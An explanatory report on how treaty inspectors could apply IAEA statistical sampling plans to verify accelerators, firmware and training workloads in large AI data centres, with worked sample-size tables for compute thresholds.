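# Statistical sampling of accelerators and racks in AI facility inspections

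## What would inspectors sample in an AI facility, and why not check everything?

Statistical sampling means judging a large collection by examining a random selection from it, as auditors do with invoices and factories do with finished parts. Inspectors of an AI facility would sample accelerators, which are data-centre processors built for AI computation, such as NVIDIA's H100. Training an advanced AI model occupies thousands of accelerators for weeks or months, so people who write about limits on AI development have tended to look to hardware to check whether developers follow the rules.

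The operator (the company or agency running the facility) would submit a declaration listing its accelerators, their locations, their firmware and their purposes. An inspector would then have days rather than months to verify the list in a building that may hold a hundred thousand accelerators. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, has worked on a closely related problem for decades. No inspectorate yet applies the IAEA's sampling plans to AI.

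### Inside the facility

A large AI data centre has halls filled with rows of racks (tall cabinets), and in recent designs each rack works as a single machine. NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components* describes one such rack, the GB300 NVL72, in which nine switch trays connect 72 accelerators to one another. Supermicro (2025), which sells these racks, lists 18 compute trays in each, with four accelerators and two general-purpose processors per tray. The racks need liquid cooling. In the closely related GB200 rack, according to NVIDIA, liquid runs through manifolds and then through cold plates attached to the processors. For an inspector to see an accelerator, somebody therefore has to pull a tray out of a working rack and probably lift off a cold plate.

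An imaginary facility of 1,389 such racks would hold 100,008 accelerators in 25,002 compute trays (all calculations about this facility are this report's own). Lenovo gives 118 kilowatts of liquid-cooled power and 18 kilowatts of air-cooled power for its version of the rack, so the racks alone would draw about 189 megawatts.

Such a facility would be easy to find. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres larger than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. They also cite a count by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, of some 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, 15 per cent of them in facilities that Epoch has identified. Those facilities hold about three million chips, thirty times as many as the imaginary one. The open question for sites of this size is what happens inside them.

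### Three things to check

Inspectors first check whether the right accelerator is present. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, notes that manufacturers often burn a serial number into the chip, which an inspector can read physically or over a digital connection. A serial number that matches the list shows that this is the listed accelerator and that the owner has not secretly sold it.

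Inspectors would also check the firmware, the low-level software that controls the device, because a treaty might well rely on it. In Shavit's scheme, the firmware logs the accelerator's activity, so an operator who installed a different version could train whatever it liked without leaving evidence of a violation in the log.

The third check concerns the workload, the computation that the accelerator carried out. A rule might cap the computation used to train any one model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps of training). Inspecting the hardware helps least with this check because, as Shavit points out, training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse take the same machines and differ at most in code and data. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) reach a similar view in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*: inspectors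 could probably catch unauthorised training only if the chips themselves keep activity logs. The order of the checks matters because a log is of little use to an inspector who does not know what firmware wrote it or which device it came from.

### Why not all 100,008?

A full count is at least conceivable for the simplest check, reading serial numbers. At one minute each, which is optimistic given the cold plates, reading 100,008 of them takes 1,667 hours, or about 21 working days for a team of ten. Those 208 inspector-days are more inspector time than states are used to. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, quotes an IAEA publication according to which a stock check at a large nuclear facility can take up to ten inspectors 7 to 14 days, or at most 140 inspector-days.

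All 100,008 accelerators could instead report their own serial numbers and firmware over the network with little effort. In this process, called remote attestation, each device signs a statement of its identity and the firmware it runs. But the operator keeps physical control of the devices, and Shavit writes that hardware security specialists generally accept that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine such mechanisms. Most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide, so Shavit wants inspectors to look at the hardware as well.

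That look takes the most time. Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so the imaginary facility would need up to 100 inspector-years. The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021, according to Shavit, so a single site could occupy more than a third of a force that size for a year. The rate is an untested guess, but even if inspectors were ten times faster, the site could still occupy ten of them for a year.

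Inspections also disrupt the operator's work. Accelerators in a training run work in step, so stopping one can hold up the others. In a rough cost estimate, Baker assumed that examining one chip puts 100 out of use for a day. Baker also expects the users of AI chips to resist inspection for fear of spies and saboteurs, and every tray an inspector opens gives them another reason to resist. Shavit proposes taking the chosen accelerators to a neutral site after removing the storage. That may work for a few hundred accelerators, but hardly for a whole facility.

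A long count also gives the operator time to cheat. While inspectors work through one hall, the operator can move accelerators they have already seen into racks they have not reached, so that inspectors count them twice. The IAEA calls this "borrowing" when it happens between nuclear facilities, and sometimes inspects several sites at once to prevent it.

A random sample avoids most of this, provided the operator does not learn in advance which accelerators the inspectors will ask for. An operator who knew could fix only those beforehand. If an operator has tampered with one accelerator in a hundred, a random sample of 300 will include at least one that was tampered with about 95 times in 100.

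### How the IAEA does it

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. The facility operator keeps accounts of that material and takes stock periodically, and the state sends reports to the IAEA. Inspectors visit during the stocktaking or soon after it, compare the operator's itemised list with the state's reports, then pick items at random and measure them. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*

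The vocabulary of nuclear safeguards applies to accelerators with some adjustment. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) describes the operator's itemised list as the basis for checking a stock, and the operator's declaration would serve the same purpose in an AI facility. The IAEA defines a *defect* as a statistically significant difference between the declared amount of material and the amount that inspectors measure. In a gross defect, all or most of the material is missing; in a partial defect, some fraction remains; and in a bias defect, only a small part is missing.

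For accelerators, it is natural to define a defect more widely, as any item that does not match its declaration because it is missing, substituted, altered or misused. The three grades fit some of these cases better than others. An empty slot is a gross defect. If computing time is counted as the "material", an accelerator that spends 5% of its hours on undeclared work is something like a bias defect. Altered firmware fits none of the grades, because the whole accelerator is present but cannot be trusted.

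A *stratum* is a group of items with similar physical and chemical characteristics whose declared values are based on the same accounting method. The IAEA makes a separate sampling plan for each stratum because inspectors can learn little about spent fuel from testing fresh fuel. If every accelerator in the imaginary facility were the same model, with the same firmware version and declared use, the whole building could form a single stratum. If the operator trained models in half the halls and answered users' queries in the other half, there would be two strata.

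The IAEA also distinguishes two kinds of test. An *attributes test* gives a yes-or-no result, such as whether anyone has tampered with a seal. Checking a serial number against the list is also an attributes test. In a *variables test*, the inspector measures something on a continuous scale, such as the weight of a container, and checks whether the result differs from the declared value by more than measurement error would explain. For an accelerator, the quantity might be the power it draws or the time it needs for a set calculation.

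Accelerators are easier to account for than uranium powder or gas because they can be counted. Plants that process uranium in those forms never get their records to match their stock exactly, so inspectors have to decide how large a gap is suspicious. The IAEA treats reactors and fuel stores as "item facilities", where the material stays in separate, countable pieces, so the gap should be zero and inspectors investigate any other figure. An AI data centre is much more like a fuel store, since an accelerator is either in its slot or not. But the IAEA's definition also requires that the items stay unaltered while they are in the facility, and data-centre operators replace failed accelerators and update firmware all the time. Even an honest list would go out of date quickly, so inspectors would also need a record of changes.

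### From uranium to accelerators

Two papers brought the idea to AI in 2023. Shavit proposed that inspectors check a random sample of an owner's chips instead of all of them, and calculated how many they would need to check to catch a large training run that broke the rules. Shavit concluded that an inspectorate about the size of the IAEA could cover the whole world for the largest runs. That estimate assumed ten million chips worldwide, and the count that Koopmanschap and Barten cite is already twice as high.

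Baker included the same step in a system based on the nuclear model. States would report the location, specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip. At a declared data centre, inspectors would name a random sample of identifiers, and the operator would give them access to those chips so they could check that each one was there. Baker suggested a minimum stay for chips at a data centre, so that an operator could not claim that a missing chip had left the day before. Inspectors would also check a random sample of chips for signs of tampering, possibly on the same visit.

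Baker also described an inspection in which the team counts the chips in the server rooms and searches areas that supposedly hold none, because sampling from a list cannot catch an accelerator that was never on it. The nuclear record gives reason to take this gap seriously. Baker found no case of a state diverting a significant quantity of material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards, but the same system repeatedly failed to detect secret facilities. Baker presented all this to show that nuclear methods could carry over to AI, and said explicitly that it was not a policy suggestion.

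Most later authors still include inspections. Wasil and colleagues list data-centre inspections as one of ten verification methods. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements, seven of which include on-site inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would make inspections secondary to continuous monitoring of things like power grids and chip exports, and do not address whether a treaty is politically achievable.

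No such treaty or inspectorate exists. The closest governments have come is a dialogue between the United States and China, which was announced in September 2026 and was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Its stated purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and the two governments also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Neither government mentions inspections in the passages quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

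Before the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would cover best practices for testing advanced models and keeping human judgment in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards he said the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that this agreement appeared in no written statement from the talks. The same report quotes Trump as saying that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

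## How many accelerators must be checked to find a given number of defects?

The number of accelerators that inspectors would have to examine at the imaginary facility, which has 100,008, depends on how many defects they want to be able to detect and what chance of missing them all they can accept. If the facility contains 1,000 defects, a sample of about 230 gives a 90 per cent chance of drawing at least one. If it contains only 10, the same chance requires a sample of more than 20,000.

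The calculation makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that tests detect every defect in the sample, although a real firmware check may miss tampering. The second is that a single defect fails the facility, although some mismatches will have innocent causes. The IAEA (1982) also makes the second assumption when it plans yes-or-no checks in its technical manual on safeguards statistics. It sets the acceptance number (the largest number of discrepancies at which a facility still passes) to zero, because that keeps the sample as small as possible.

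### The chance of drawing no defect

Suppose that two of ten accelerators are defective and an inspector picks three at random. The first pick is sound with probability 8/10. If it is sound, seven of the remaining nine are too, so the second pick is sound with probability 7/9. If the second is also sound, the third is sound with probability 6/8. The probability that all three are sound is the product of these, about 0.47, so the inspector has about a 53% chance of picking at least one defective accelerator.

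For N accelerators, of which r are defective, and a sample of n, the same multiplication runs over n picks:

chance of no defect = (N − r)/N × (N − r − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − r − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

If r of N accelerators are defective, the probability that a random sample of n contains no defective ones is C(N − r, n) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the number of samples with only sound accelerators divided by the number of possible samples. For example, if two of ten accelerators are defective and inspectors check three, there are 56 ways to pick three from the eight sound ones and 120 ways to pick three from all ten, so the probability is 56/120, or about 0.47.

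This is the hypergeometric distribution, which applies when items are drawn without replacement. In *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, Bevill, Krieger and colleagues give the chance of drawing exactly i defects as C(r, i) × C(N − r, n − i) / C(N, n). The IAEA needs this probability for each value of i because its tests can miss defects, and a sample with three defects gives a test three chances to detect one. With perfect tests, only the case i = 0 matters, and the *detection probability* equals the *selection probability*, which is one minus the chance of drawing no defects.

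All this assumes that inspectors choose each accelerator at random. The IAEA's glossary also lists systematic sampling, which takes items at a fixed interval, such as every fifth one. This could fail badly in a data centre. Taking every 432nd accelerator from a list sorted by rack and slot would give a sample of the right size, 231 or 232. But 432 is a multiple of 72, the number of accelerators in each rack, so the whole sample would come from the same slot position. An operator who foresaw this could put all 1,000 defects in one slot position, across 1,000 racks. Even with a random starting point, inspectors would then have at most one chance in 72 of finding any defects.

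### The IAEA's formula

Inspectors usually start with the chance of a miss they will accept, which the IAEA calls β, and need to find the sample size n. Solving the exact expression for n takes trial and error, so the IAEA uses an approximation.

The approximation is easiest to derive by following the defects instead of the picks. The first defect escapes if it is among the N − n accelerators that nobody picks, which has probability (N − n)/N, or 1 − n/N. Given that, the next one escapes with probability (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), and so on through all r of them. The product is exactly the same chance of no defect as before. As long as r is small compared with N, the factors are almost equal, so one can treat them all as 1 − n/N. The chance of missing every defect is then (1 − n/N)^r. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the IAEA's formula:

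n = N(1 − β^(1/r)), rounded up to the next whole number

Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann's *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination* gives the formula before solving for n, as 1 − n/N = β^(1/r). The left side is the share of the facility that inspectors leave unchecked.

The IAEA's 1982 manual gives an example from a uranium fuel plant with a feed stock of 12,000 items of 20 kilograms each. Inspectors want to detect the loss of 1,500 kilograms. Someone who empties items completely must empty 75 to take that much, so r is 75. With β at 5 per cent, the formula gives 469.87, so inspectors check 470 items.

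The approximation is conservative because it overstates the chance of a miss, which makes the sample slightly too large. The true factors are 1 − n/N, 1 − n/(N − 1), 1 − n/(N − 2) and so on, each a little smaller than the one before, but the approximation treats them all as equal to the first. The error is largest when defects are a big share of a small population. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, give the example of 100 items of which 50 are bad. An auditor who draws one item has a 50 per cent chance of getting a bad one, but the approximation gives 39.5 per cent. That is the correct figure for a different scheme, which selects each item independently with a probability of 1 per cent and so sometimes selects none.

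For such cases the 1982 manual gives a closer approximation, n = (1 − β^(1/r)) × (N − (r − 1)/2). However large the facility, the two formulas never differ by more than half the natural logarithm of 1/β, which is 1.2 accelerators at β = 10 per cent. Consistent with this, Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that, in every case relevant to safeguards, the exact sample was the same as the one from the IAEA's formula or smaller by one, two or three. They consider the exact method worthwhile where samples are expensive. For 1,000 defects in the imaginary facility, the exact method gives 229 and the IAEA's formula gives 231.

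Other shortcuts are less reliable. *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification* (Wendelberger, 2022) found that approximations used in nuclear material audits can also give samples that are too small, leaving an auditor more confident than the result justifies.

### Sample sizes for 100,008 accelerators

The IAEA commonly uses three verification levels, called random low, medium and high, which correspond to detection probabilities of 20, 50 and 90 per cent. The table applies the IAEA's formula to the imaginary facility at these levels and at the 95 per cent used in the 1982 example (own arithmetic).

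| Defects in the facility | 20% (low) | 50% (medium) | 90% (high) | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 | 70 | 231 | 300 |
| 100 | 223 | 691 | 2,277 | 2,952 |
| 10 | 2,207 | 6,698 | 20,569 | 25,889 |
| 1 | 20,002 | 50,004 | 90,008 | 95,008 |

Which row applies depends on how much diverted or misused hardware would be enough to matter, which is a judgement about AI rather than statistics. This judgement affects the workload much more than the choice of level does. At Shavit's assumed rate of 1,000 accelerators per inspector per year, the sample of 231 takes one inspector about 12 weeks, and the sample of 20,569 takes more than 20 inspector-years. Sampling gives no advantage in the bottom row, because the chance of catching one particular accelerator equals the share of the facility that inspectors check.

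Within a row, greater certainty requires a larger sample. With 1,000 defects, a sample of about 70 accelerators has a 50 per cent chance of missing them all, and each further 70 halves that chance, to about 6 per cent after 280. To be certain of finding at least one of the 1,000 defects, inspectors would have to check 99,009 accelerators, which is almost the whole facility and one more than the number of sound accelerators.

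The table treats the facility as one stratum. Suppose instead that it has two strata of 50,004 accelerators each, one for training and one for answering queries. An operator who wants 1,000 defects could put them all in one stratum or divide them between the two. The IAEA's 1982 manual shows that inspectors need no extra protection against this if they size the sample in each stratum as if it held all the defects. Here that means checking 116 accelerators in each stratum, 232 in total. If the operator puts 600 defects in one stratum and 400 in the other, the inspectors have about a 25 per cent chance of finding none of the 600 and about a 39 per cent chance of finding none of the 400. Their chance of finding no defects in either stratum is only about 10 per cent, as it would be if all the defects were in one stratum.

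The manual's result applies to items that have been emptied completely and tests that always detect this. Bevill and colleagues allow for measurements that miss small shortfalls, and their result is less reassuring. In their plutonium example, inspectors had at least a 90.8 per cent chance of detecting a diversion confined to any one of four strata. The chance fell to 84.6 per cent when the diverter spread the diversion over several strata in the way hardest to detect.

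### Larger facilities

Whether a facility five times as large needs a sample five times as large depends on what stays fixed as the facility grows. The next table compares the imaginary facility with one of 500,000 accelerators, for a 90 per cent chance of detection (own arithmetic).

| What the sample must catch | 100,008 accelerators | 500,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Defects in 1% of accelerators | 231 | 231 |
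| 1,000 defects | 231 | 1,150 |
| 100 defects | 2,277 | 11,382 |

If 1 per cent of the accelerators are defective, each pick has about a 1 in 100 chance of hitting a defect, however many accelerators the facility has. After 231 picks, the chance of having found no defects is about 10 per cent in either facility. The total number of accelerators matters a little only when the sample is a noticeable fraction of it. A site with 1,000 accelerators, 10 of them defective, needs 206 picks to reach the same 10 per cent chance.

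If the number of defects stays at 1,000, each pick in the larger facility has one chance in 500 of finding one, and the inspectors need about five times as many picks. Checking 231 accelerators there would give them a 37 per cent chance of finding a defect instead of 90 per cent.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), a paper on tampering with compressed language models, gives a short proof of lower and upper bounds on the required sample size. A sample of n accelerators contains on average n × r/N defects, and the chance of drawing at least one cannot be higher than that average, so n must be at least (1 − β) × N/r. A sample of N/r times the natural logarithm of 1/β is always enough. At 90 per cent detection, the required sample therefore lies between 0.9 and 2.3 times N/r. It is at the lower end with a single defect and close to the upper end with 100 or more, as long as they make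 up only a small share of the facility. In the latter case, a usable rule of thumb is 2.3 divided by the fraction of accelerators that are defective.

A random sample is therefore good at finding widespread cheating and poor at finding a handful of bad items. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that an auditor who samples a tenth of a dataset has a more than 99 per cent chance of catching at least one of fifty bad items, but only a 10 per cent chance of catching a single bad item. Arms control inspectors face the same difficulty. In *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, Huber (2026) considers how inspectors might search 7,852 Starlink satellites for hidden nuclear warheads. Checking a random tenth of the satellites gives a 37 per cent chance of finding at least one of five warheads, or 41 per cent if the test never missed. Huber's inspectors would have to visit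 every satellite to have a 90 per cent chance of finding a single warhead.

An operator could exploit this by adding accelerators without defects. Bańka and Chudziak (2026) demonstrate the effect in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, using factual claims instead of hardware. They checked five random claims from each set, and some sets contained two false claims. Of the sets with false claims, 22 per cent passed when each set had 10 claims, and 88 per cent passed when true claims were added to bring each set to 80. Similarly, an operator hiding 1,000 defects is least likely to be caught if it hides them in its largest facility, unless inspectors enlarge the sample to match.

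### What a clean sample proves

Suppose that inspectors check 231 accelerators at the imaginary facility and find no defects. If the facility had contained 1,000 defects or more, they would have found at least one about nine times out of ten. This does not mean there is a 90 per cent probability that the operator has complied, because the IAEA's detection probability, as Bevill and colleagues define it, assumes that a diversion has taken place. It measures how well the inspection detects cheating and does not account for how common cheating is.

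To turn the chance of detecting defects into the chance that an operator who passes complies, inspectors need a prior probability, meaning their estimate before the inspection that the operator complies. Suppose that of 1,000 facilities like this one, 800 comply and 200 each hide 1,000 defects. All 800 compliant facilities pass, and the sample exposes 180 of the other 200 and passes 20. So 820 facilities pass, of which 800, or 97.6 per cent, comply. A clean sample therefore raises the inspectors' confidence that an operator complies from 80 to 97.6 per cent.

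Bańka and Chudziak call this figure the predictive value of a pass. If p is the prior probability of compliance and q is the chance that a violator passes, it equals p / (p + (1 − p) × q). With the same sample and a prior of 50 per cent, a clean result gives a 91 per cent probability of compliance. With a prior of 10 per cent, it gives only 53 per cent. The two sides in a treaty may well start from different priors and so draw different conclusions from the same clean inspection.

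A clean result multiplies the odds of compliance by a factor that does not depend on the prior. At 90 per cent detection the factor is ten, which would raise odds of 4 to 1 to 40 to 1. At the medium level it is only two, and at the low level it is 1.25, which would raise the 80 per cent in the example to just 83 per cent. A single clean inspection at the low level is therefore weak evidence of compliance. Such inspections may still deter, especially if they recur. Ten of them, each with a fresh random sample, would have about an 89 per cent chance of catching an operator who left the same 1,000 defects in place throughout.

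The same formula can also set the sample size. Bańka and Chudziak suggest accepting a pass only if the predictive value exceeds L / (V + L), where V is the benefit of clearing a compliant party and L is the loss from clearing a violator. If the loss is 99 times the benefit, the threshold is 99 per cent. With a prior of 80 per cent, the inspectors must then reduce the chance of a miss to about 4 per cent, which takes 321 accelerators instead of 231. Agreeing on the prior and the losses is the hard part.

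These examples also assume that an operator either complies fully or hides 1,000 defects. An operator who knows how the inspectors planned their sample has a reason to hide fewer. The sample of 231 has only a 21 per cent chance of including at least one defect if there are 100, and about a 2 per cent chance if there are 10. If the 200 violators in the example each hid 100 defects, about 159 of them would pass, and a clean sample would raise the inspectors' confidence that an operator complies from 80 to only 83 per cent.

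## How much diverted or misused hardware should the sample be able to catch?

The sample size depends mostly on how many defects the sample must be able to catch. For nuclear material, the IAEA bases that number on how much material is needed for a bomb. The nearest equivalent for AI is how much computation is needed for a forbidden model, and people disagree about whether any estimate of that amount would stay valid.

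### The nuclear yardstick

The IAEA's benchmark is the *significant quantity*, roughly the amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a bomb. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235), and 75 kilograms of uranium-235 for less enriched uranium. These figures differ from critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction, because they allow for material lost in processing and manufacture.

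Inspectors get the number of defects by dividing the goal quantity by the average content of one item and rounding up. Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 2.5 kilograms of plutonium in each. Taking 8 kilograms means emptying 3.2 cans, so at least four cans must be defective. The sample-size formula then gives 88 cans for a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of the four.

The IAEA also sets a goal for timeliness. Its inspectors must be able to conclude that nobody has diverted a significant quantity between one stocktaking and the next, and they also check periodically for an abrupt diversion, one carried out in a single action. Under the IAEA's standard criteria, how urgently inspectors need to detect a diversion depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts, assuming it has already built and tested the equipment. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days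 for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 weeks for pure plutonium compounds, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in spent fuel and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium.

### Counting accelerators instead of kilograms

Shavit makes the same kind of division for AI. Let H be the number of FLOP in a forbidden training run, a the number one accelerator performs per day, and T the number of days available. The run takes H/a accelerator-days, so the operator needs at least H/(aT) accelerators.

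Shavit counts an H100 as performing 10^15 FLOP per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP per day. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 1.16 million H100-days, which is about 3,170 H100s for a year or 38,600 for 30 days.

The imaginary facility has newer accelerators. The figures below assume that each runs at 3 × 10^15 FLOP per second, the speed Shavit assumed in 2023 for chips several years later. This is a stand-in for a 2026 accelerator, not a manufacturer's specification. At that speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 1,057 accelerators for a year or 12,861 for 30 days. In a year, 1,000 accelerators, the number of defects in the earlier examples, could therefore complete a run of slightly under 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors need a sample of 218 to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,057 defects (own arithmetic).

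Few developers publish enough to show how much computation their largest models took. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Training gpt-oss-120B over a year would occupy only 53 accelerators at the imaginary facility, and inspectors would need to check 4,252 to have a 90 per cent chance of catching at least one of them. Shavit's largest projected run (1.3 × 10^28 FLOP) would keep all 100,008 accelerators busy for about 500 days.

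H/(aT) is a minimum because it is the number of accelerators needed if every one works at full speed throughout. Scher and colleagues assume 50 per cent utilisation when they estimate training costs. At that rate, the run of 10^26 FLOP would need 2,114 accelerators for a year, and a sample of 109 would be enough. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would require a larger sample, because accelerators typically do about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit as in 16-bit. Scher and colleagues would count either the 16-bit equivalent or the operations actually performed, whichever is higher, so an operator training in 8-bit would reach the limit with about half as many accelerators.

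If the evidence comes from logs of past activity, nothing an accelerator logged before the run passed the limit proves a violation, since the operator could have stopped there. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs that reach at least twice H. Inspectors who want that guarantee for runs of 10^26 FLOP must plan for 5 × 10^25, which means 529 accelerators and a sample of 435.

The division also assumes that all items are alike. Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017), in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans*, point out that the IAEA's planning method treats every item in a stratum as holding the average amount, while a diverter would empty as few items as possible. An AI facility with several generations of accelerators has the same problem. If half the accelerators in the imaginary facility were H100s, the average speed would be 2 × 10^15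 FLOP per second. Inspectors using that average would expect 1,586 defects and check 146 accelerators. But an operator who used only the faster accelerators would need 1,057, and the inspectors' chance of catching any would fall from 90 to 79 per cent. Inspectors can avoid this by making each generation its own stratum.

### How soon the inspectors must know

Somebody who diverts plutonium still has to make a bomb from it, which gives the IAEA time to detect the diversion. A training run leaves no similar delay, because the model is finished when the run ends. Shavit notes that people can then copy its weights (the numbers that make up the model) undetected and run the model on consumer hardware. Scher and colleagues also want to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them, since governments would otherwise have to control their use as well. The inspectors' deadline is therefore the end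 of the run or earlier.

Inspectors can check more often without checking more accelerators in total. A run of 10^26 FLOP that must finish in 30 days occupies 12,861 accelerators, so a sample of 18 has a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Twelve such samples a year come to 216 accelerators, almost the same as the single annual sample of 218. An operator who spreads the run over a year on 1,057 accelerators has about a 17 per cent chance of being caught in each monthly sample and about a 90 per cent chance over the year. Shavit likewise found that stretching out a run hardly helps a cheater, because inspectors get more chances to sample each chip. Stretching it out does delay discovery, since the chance that inspectors have caught this operator does not pass one half until the fourth month.

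All 100,008 accelerators together could perform 10^26 FLOP in under four days, so a run could start and finish between two monthly visits. Such a run would use every accelerator, so sampling one would be enough to detect it if that accelerator kept a trustworthy record, but inspectors would read the record only after the model was finished. To catch a run before it passes the limit, Shavit suggests setting the target at a fraction of H and sampling on a rolling basis. For a run this fast, inspectors would need to be on site almost constantly.

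### What the proposed limits would require

Only four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set numerical limits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) would ban training runs above 10^25 FLOP. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would ban runs above 10^27 FLOP and require licences above 10^25.

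Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose much lower limits. They would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. They would also ban post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23, because by mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and openly released the weights of many of them.

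The table converts these limits, and 10^26 for comparison, into numbers of defects and the sample sizes that give a 90 per cent chance of detection at the imaginary facility. It assumes that one site does the whole run at full speed.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Accelerators needed for a year | Sample once a year | Accelerators needed for 30 days | Sample every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 10,570 | 22 | more than the site has | – |
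| 10^26 | 1,057 | 218 | 12,861 | 18 |
| 10^25 | 106 | 2,149 | 1,287 | 179 |
| 10^24 | 11 | 18,889 | 129 | 1,770 |
| 10^23 | 2 | 68,383 | 13 | 16,234 |
| 10^22 | 1 | 90,008 | 2 | 68,383 |

At Shavit's assumed inspection rate, the annual sample takes about two inspector-years for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and about 19 for 10^24. For thresholds below 10^24, inspectors would have to check most of the hardware in the building. A single accelerator passes 10^22 FLOP in 39 days, so sampling would not help at that threshold.

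These figures apply to accelerators misused in place. If an operator secretly moves accelerators elsewhere, the relevant limit is the largest cluster allowed without supervision. Aguirre would require licences for clusters above 10^18 FLOP per second. Miotti and colleagues would require them above 10^17, which 34 of the facility's accelerators, or less than half a rack, would reach. Inspectors would have to sample 6,549 accelerators to have a 90 per cent chance of catching the removal of 34. Scher and colleagues allow no more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities, and six of the newer accelerators exceed that. Inspectors would have to sample 31,874 to have the same chance of catching the removal of six.

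*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes another way to use such a limit. The operator keeps a register of what each chip did, inspectors verify as much of it as they can, and the operator then argues that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. The imaginary facility has 36.5 million accelerator-days in a year. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 1 per cent of them, so inspectors would have to verify about 99 per cent. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 0.01 per cent, or 56 minutes a year on each accelerator, and repairs and restarts could easily leave larger gaps in an honest operator's register.

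### Can AI have a significant quantity?

Unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, which depends on physics, the computation needed for a model falls as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If 10^26 FLOP is enough for a dangerous model today, about 10^24 will be enough in four years on that trend. Inspectors at the imaginary facility would start with a sample of 218 and need 651 after one year, 1,933 after two, 5,595 after three and 15,167 after four, even if the accelerators stayed the same. Faster accelerators would require even larger samples, because each could do more of the run.

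The decline can also be sudden. According to the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. An advance of that size would immediately raise the required sample from 218 to 1,555, and inspectors might not learn of the advance until later.

Operators could also pool accelerators from several sites. Scher and Thiergart worry that sites with about 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this with splitting bank deposits to stay under the reporting limit, and calls distributed training the strongest sceptical argument in the literature on controlling AI through hardware. Startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, but it is unclear whether these methods can keep up with the most advanced models.

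Suppose that an operator divides the run of 10^26 FLOP among ten facilities the size of the imaginary one, using 106 accelerators in each. Inspectors who visit one facility and check 218 accelerators have a 21 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 106. Checking 218 at all ten brings the chance back to 90 per cent but takes ten times as many checks. To deal with collusion, Shavit treats all owners as one and samples the world's whole stock. If that stock is the 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, and all are treated as H100s, the annual sample would be about 14,700 for a run of 10^26 and 1.4 million for a run of 10^24. At Shavit's rate, the first sample would need 15 inspectors and the second 1,400.

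Shavit nevertheless defends a limit near the frontier. He thinks the runs that matter most are probably those that produce the most advanced models, because society needs time to adapt to their new abilities, and that inspectors should be able to catch such runs with few samples for the foreseeable future. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that the computation used for the most advanced models grows four- to fivefold each year. If the limit also rose fourfold in a year, the sample at the imaginary facility would fall from 218 to 55.

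The two sides therefore disagree partly because they have different dangers in mind. If the danger is that someone gets ahead of everyone else, the limit can rise with the frontier and sampling gets easier. If the danger is a fixed ability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, the limit has to fall as algorithms improve, and sampling soon gets very expensive. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a limit on training works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and the models people can train below the limit stay harmless. The second condition is harder for Shavit's position to meet, because a limit that follows the frontier allows models next year that it would have stopped this year.

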